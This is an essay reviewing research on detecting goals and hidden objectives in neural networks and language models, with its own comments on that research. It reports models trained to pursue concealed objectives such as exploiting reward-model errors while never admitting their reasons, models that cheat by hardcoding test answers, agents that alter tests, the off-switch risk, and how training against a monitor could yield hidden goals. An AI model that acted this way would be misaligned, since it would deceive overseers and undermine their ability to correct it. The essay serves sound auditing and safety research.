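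The weights between the channels show how the network makes a plan. Some weights start short pieces of path next to boxes and targets, and others extend each piece one square at a time, with a bias toward straight lines. Obstacles such as walls produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase its last few steps, so that another route can replace it. Where paths conflict, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues used this understanding to improve the agent, which had trained only on ten-by-ten boards. When they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a level on a forty-by-forty board.

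They also edited the box and agent path channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it had chosen, and succeeded 88.1% of the time. These edits changed the agent's plan, which is different from changing its goal. That goal, getting boxes onto targets, seems to lie partly in the channels that mark the target squares and partly in the weights that start paths from them. This is target information by Colognese's definition. It is less clear that it meets the condition set by Hubinger and colleagues, because the network compares paths by the strength of their activations, which need not be an explicit score for how good an outcome is.

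The network also doesn't obviously have the kind of slot that Wentworth wants. If someone marked an empty square as a target in the relevant channels and the agent pushed a box there, it might only have mistaken the square for a target, like the mouse with the edited cheese channels. Giving the agent a new goal, such as keeping boxes away from targets, would probably require changing how it builds paths. A network can therefore plan without having a goal that is easy to replace. The maze network, by contrast, had a partly replaceable target, but no one had shown that it plans.

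Sokoban is a favourable case because its rules are simple and the network's activations keep the layout of the board. Even there, 21 of the 96 channels had no clear meaning. The main findings did hold in four other networks that Taufeeque and colleagues trained separately.

### Are goals there to be found?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, a more basic objection that would apply even if researchers could read every channel. It proposes studying goal-directedness as something that emerges when several agents interact. On this view, a goal is partly a description that an observer chooses because it helps predict a system.

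The Sokoban network illustrates the problem. An observer might say that its goal is to put boxes on targets, finish levels, or get reward. In ordinary Sokoban these goals are equivalent, and the path channels would look the same under each description. Full knowledge of the mechanism might tell the observer what the network would do in a modified game where the goals were no longer equivalent. But the network may contain nothing that makes one of them its real goal in the game it learned.

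Colognese's last post on detecting objectives came before this paper, so any reply from him has to be reconstructed. His best reply is probably that an overseer needs to know which outcomes the system will steer towards in new situations and which internal changes would alter them, and that this doesn't require a uniquely correct description. Experiments can answer both questions, and two observers who disagree about the word "goal" should still agree on whether editing a path channel changed where the box went. This reply would fit his earlier demand that a notion of an objective be predictive.

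The Sokoban results give me no reason to reject that reply, but the reply makes his project depend on choosing the right situations to predict. Behavioural tests have the same problem, because they can miss an agent's goal if nobody thinks to move the cheese.

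## What a method for detecting goals would have to achieve

Colognese doesn't list the requirements for a goal detector in one place, but his April 2023 argument about an ideal overseer implies that the detector must find every objective in the system, each before the system brings about the corresponding outcome. A single undetected objective, such as disabling the off-switch, could permanently end the overseer's control.

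Inspecting the system once, at the end of training, isn't enough either, because its objectives may change in deployment as it picks up new subgoals or as developers update it with feedback. The overseer would have to keep inspecting it for as long as it ran.

The method would also have to make what it found understandable to people. An AI may sort the world into concepts that people don't have, and researchers call the problem of matching its concepts to human ones ontology identification. Colognese suggests training a separate model to predict the outcome from the AI's internals, or using the AI's own predictions. But a prediction can leave out what matters. For example, a predicted video of the future might show people who look happy without showing that something had forced them to look that way.

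Even with a full description of the outcome, somebody must judge whether it is good. Colognese mostly assumes that the overseer can do this. His fallback is to allow only objectives that the overseer can judge and to shut the system down when the overseer finds any other, which would limit people to systems with fairly simple goals. He also told a reader that governments would have to regulate which objectives developers may install, so governments would need access to the detector's results.

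Finally, the detector has to work on a deceptively aligned system, which has a reason to hide its goal.

### A first attempt in mazes

In *High-level interpretability*, Colognese and Jose tested a much simpler detector on three networks that took an image of a whole maze as input. One had learned to move a mouse to the cheese, and another to move it to the top right-hand corner. The third had the same architecture but random weights.

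Colognese and Jose trained probes on the networks' activations to locate objects in the maze. A network that seeks the cheese needs information about the cheese's location until it chooses a move, while one that heads for the corner can discard it. They therefore predicted that probes would locate the cheese better in the later layers of the cheese-seeking network than in those of the other two. The results confirmed this and showed the same difference in the middle layers. Probes beat the baseline score of 0.5 even on the random network, probably because its layers preserve some of the picture's layout.

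They then gave the cheese-seeking network mazes that also contained a red gem. They predicted that its middle and later layers would keep the locations of the cheese and the mouse but not that of the gem, which the network didn't need. This prediction also held, and the gem scores were about as low as in the random network. The gem was harder to locate than the cheese even in the original picture, so its low scores might partly reflect how it looks. But the mouse was even harder to locate in the picture, and the later layers still tracked it easily.

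Colognese and Jose also worked through how a hypothetical overseer might use such scores. The overseer worries that a network trained to seek cheese actually has the gem as its objective. It lets the network make one move in a maze, records the picture and the activations, resets everything and repeats this 1,500 times. It then trains probes on the recordings and shuts the network down if the gem scores higher than the cheese. The cheese scored higher, so the overseer let the network run. This illustrates the procedure but hardly tests it, because Colognese and Jose took the scores from the earlier experiment with the gem and already knew the network's objective. They didn't expect the method to detect objectives robustly in future agents.

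The mock detector does meet the requirement about timing, since it needs only one move from each maze. It fails most of the others, and Colognese and Jose are open about how:

- The detector can't tell seeking the cheese from avoiding it, so an AI that promoted human flourishing and one that prevented it might look the same.
- The detector can't recognise the goal of reaching the top right-hand corner. All the networks kept track of the corner, perhaps because its position is easy to work out from the outline of the maze, so a high score didn't pick out the network that was going there.
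- The overseer has to supply the list of candidate goals. If the mouse wanted something other than cheese or gems, comparing those two scores wouldn't reveal it.
- Nobody knew which part of the network chose the actions. Colognese and Jose guessed that it was in the middle or later layers, because early layers usually process the picture, and they thought this guess too coarse for more complicated models.

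Most of these failures occur because a network can contain information without using it. To show that a network uses the cheese's location, researchers have to change that information and see whether the mouse goes elsewhere, as Turner and colleagues did with the cheese channels.

### What probe scores measure

Colognese and Jose treated probe scores as a stand-in for mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If C is the cheese's location and X is the picture, the mutual information between them is:

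I(C; X) = H(C) − H(C | X)

Here H(C) is the uncertainty about where the cheese is before seeing the picture, and H(C | X) is the uncertainty afterwards. If the cheese is equally likely to be on any of 16 squares, H(C) is 4 bits. The picture shows exactly where it is, so no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 4 bits.

A commenter pointed out that probe scores can't be measuring this. The network computes its activations, A, from the picture, and no computation on the picture can add information about the cheese that the picture lacked. This is the data processing inequality:

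I(C; A) ≤ I(C; X)

On a four-by-four grid, a layer that kept only the cheese's row would have 2 bits of information about the cheese's position, and no layer could have more than 4. Mutual information can therefore never be higher inside the network than in the raw picture. But probe scores can be higher inside the network. In the study, the mouse was easier to locate in the later layers than in the picture.

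A probe measures something closer to *usable* information, meaning information that a model as simple as the probe can extract. A photograph of a crowd contains the number of people in it, but a caption that gives the number is much easier to use. Colognese accepted the correction, added it to the post and said he was still thinking about the right notion to use instead.

The experimental results still hold. The cheese-seeking network made the cheese easier to locate than the other networks did, which suggests that training had put the location into a convenient form. But the score depends on the probe as well as the network. A more powerful probe might find the gem where a simple one failed, and a simple probe might miss a goal that the network stores in an awkward form, so an overseer who has to find every objective can't take a low score as proof that one is absent.

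### How to check a detector

In a 2022 post, Colognese had already proposed testing claims of this kind through auditing games with three parties. A blue team claims to have a method, for example a method for identifying which object a maze-solver is after. A red team builds models to test the claim. A judge makes sure that the blue team uses its method rather than just running the maze-solver to see where it goes. If the blue team passes, the red team designs a harder test.

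The red team might train one chess model to capture the king and another to capture the queen, two different but correlated goals. Or it might train two models to collect objects, with one model that stops pursuing them after a certain time, and ask the blue team to identify which one stops. Colognese preferred these contests to a fixed benchmark because researchers can fit their methods to the benchmark's details.

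He also named a fundamental difficulty, which is that the red team needs models whose internal properties it already knows, but can't confirm those properties without the kind of tool it is testing. Behaviour helps to some extent, since a model that plays chess well probably does some sort of optimization. It is harder to make a model that certainly does none. A model that plays random legal moves doesn't need to optimize, but it might anyway.

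This is a particular problem for goals. Colognese wants to look inside models because their behaviour can mislead an overseer, yet the red team has to label its models mostly by their behaviour. Those labels are most trustworthy for models that an overseer could have understood from their behaviour alone.

Colognese faced the same problem in 2024 when he turned to hidden cognition, or computation that behaviour doesn't reveal. He suggested comparing models that all appear to do the same task, although some are also doing something else. A method passes if it flags the hidden process before the outcome occurs and doesn't flag the ordinary models. He conceded that confirming the hidden process might require the methods being tested. Sometimes behaviour is enough to confirm it. For example, a chatbot that ends each answer with a related animal fact must have worked out the fact somewhere.

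A reader proposed a way around this for one type of computation. The proposal was to train a language model to solve knapsack problems, which ask for the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit, and train a probe to read the solution from the model's activations. The model would then be trained to refuse such problems. If the probe could still read the solutions, the model would almost certainly still be solving the problems, because a simple probe couldn't solve them itself. Another reader warned that the probe might be reading something that merely correlates with the solution. The test is also hard to apply to a goal such as deceiving the overseer, which has no solution to compare with the probe's output.

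Colognese proposed using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that people can often label, to list the concepts an AI is using. An AI assistant would then flag those unrelated to the AI's task. Unlike the maze detector, this method requires neither a list of candidate goals nor a guess about where the AI chooses its actions. But it could still confuse seeking something with avoiding it, since an AI whose job is to protect people may think about bioweapons in order to prevent them. Training an AI until the monitor stops flagging it is also risky, because this could produce an AI that pursues a hidden goal using only concepts that suit its official task.

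Colognese couldn't test the idea in 2024. The largest open model he knew of with sparse autoencoders was GPT-2-small, which has 117 million parameters and seemed too small to follow the instruction about animal facts.

### Planted goals in language models

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an auditing game much like the ones Colognese imagined. Samuel Marks and colleagues gave the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden goal of pleasing reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The red team invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and taught Haiku about them through made-up documents. It then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of them. Haiku also exploited the other five, which suggests it had learned a general objective and not just 47 separate habits.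 The red team also trained Haiku never to admit its reasons.

Four teams investigated Haiku without knowing how it had been trained. They chatted with it, asked it to rate its own personality, started its answers for it to get it to reveal hidden information, and examined its activations with sparse autoencoders. Three teams identified the goal, and the only team without access to the training data failed. The data mattered because a very small part of it described the 52 errors, and a team that found that part could work out the rest.

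The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes. The team gave Haiku a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the features that activated until they found one connected with reward-model errors. But Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text similar to that sentence worked equally well, so the team could have succeeded without looking inside the model.

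The internals were more useful for explaining a particular action. When Haiku put chocolate in an omelette, a search for similar text found only recipes, but some of the features active as it wrote were about reward-model errors. The researchers switched those features on and off and showed that the features caused Haiku to add the chocolate. This is evidence that Haiku used the information, and the maze probes couldn't provide evidence of that kind. Anthropic still says the work doesn't settle whether interpretability helps audits in practice.

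*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, had less encouraging results. The researchers trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. They replaced the human teams with an AI agent that could chat with a model and use one additional tool. Sparse autoencoders were by then available for the 70-billion-parameter model they started from, so they didn't face the obstacle that had stopped Colognese.

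With chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the target's internals, by having another model write many varied texts for the target to continue. Tools that read or altered activations improved results with some models and worsened them with others, and even at their best they performed worse than the leading tools that didn't use internals.

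Part of the trouble was that the agent misinterpreted what its tools produced. One model had learned to cheat at programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about coding and missed the cheating. Another tool altered activations to make models more honest, but they often confessed to faults they didn't have. The agent then followed false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

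The scoring was also generous by Colognese's standards. The agent could make ten guesses, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted the run as a success if any was right. An overseer deciding whether to shut a system down couldn't do much with one correct guess among nine wrong ones. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. Including ordinary models, as Colognese proposed in 2024, would measure this.

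Two other studies from 2026 had more success with narrower tasks. *Diff Mining* looks for words whose scores change when developers fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular purpose). In a test on the planted goal from Anthropic's game, it found "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language from another of the 52 errors. Such words are good clues, but someone still has to work out that the link between them is reward models.

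*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) planted three odd objectives in each of two models, including promoting a fictional dessert brand. It found features that were, on average, 5 to 22 times as active in answers that showed the objective as in ordinary ones, and suppressing them removed the behaviour completely. However, the search used whole answers in which the objective was already visible. Suppressing the features only while the model read the prompt had no effect, even at four times the strength. The method therefore found features that caused the behaviour but didn't show that an overseer could have predicted the behaviour in advance.

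### What finding a planted goal proves

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Their concern is strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets it into the garden. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may likewise do so by reflex, without intending to mislead her. To label these cases correctly, a researcher has to know what the system believes and wants, which is what the detector is supposed to detect.

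Language models make this harder because they readily play roles. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very difficult to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen. They think the instruction may have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case it wasn't lying.

Researchers who fine-tune a goal into a model still have to check whether the model has acquired it, using the same methods they would use on any other model. Before testing a new auditing method, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the models that Sheshadri and colleagues had released. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. The method worked on all seven, but if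 it had found nothing in the other six, researchers couldn't have been certain that it had missed something. There is better evidence that Haiku acquired the goal Anthropic planted, because the model exploited errors it hadn't practised exploiting, though role-playing could still be part of the explanation.

Even with correct labels, there might be nothing to detect. A chess program that searches through moves may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way of another, without having any part that represents them. An opponent could learn to expect these attacks, but the search produces each one separately, so someone looking inside the program for a common cause would find only the search. Smith and colleagues think that deception might be like this in some systems. If goals were too, Colognese's hope of listing the properties that every objective shares would probably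 fail. But some states do have a simple internal counterpart. For example, researchers have found a direction in language models' activations that reliably makes the models refuse requests. Experiments would have to show whether goals have such a counterpart, and the answer may vary from goal to goal.

Planted goals are probably among the easier ones to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model, while a goal that emerges in ordinary training may be more spread out. Their results give some support to this worry, since the agent did better on models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it than on models that had learned it from examples. Its average success rate was 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from examples and had the stronger training against confessing. A goal that arose by accident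 wouldn't come with such documents, and an overseer might have no clear "before" and "after" to compare.

Finding a planted goal shows that a method can detect a goal of that type in a model where someone knew there was something to find. It is much weaker evidence that the method would find a goal nobody intended, or that a model has no goals when the method finds none. Failures are easier to interpret, because a method that misses well-confirmed planted goals shouldn't be used to declare a model safe.

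Smith and colleagues are more optimistic about studying agents that misbehave without anyone having trained them to, such as agents that alter the tests their code is supposed to pass. These agents act as well as talk, so their actions can contradict their claims. The cause of the misbehaviour would often be unclear, and much of it might be reflex. But a detector that predicted it would have found something that nobody had deliberately trained into the agent.
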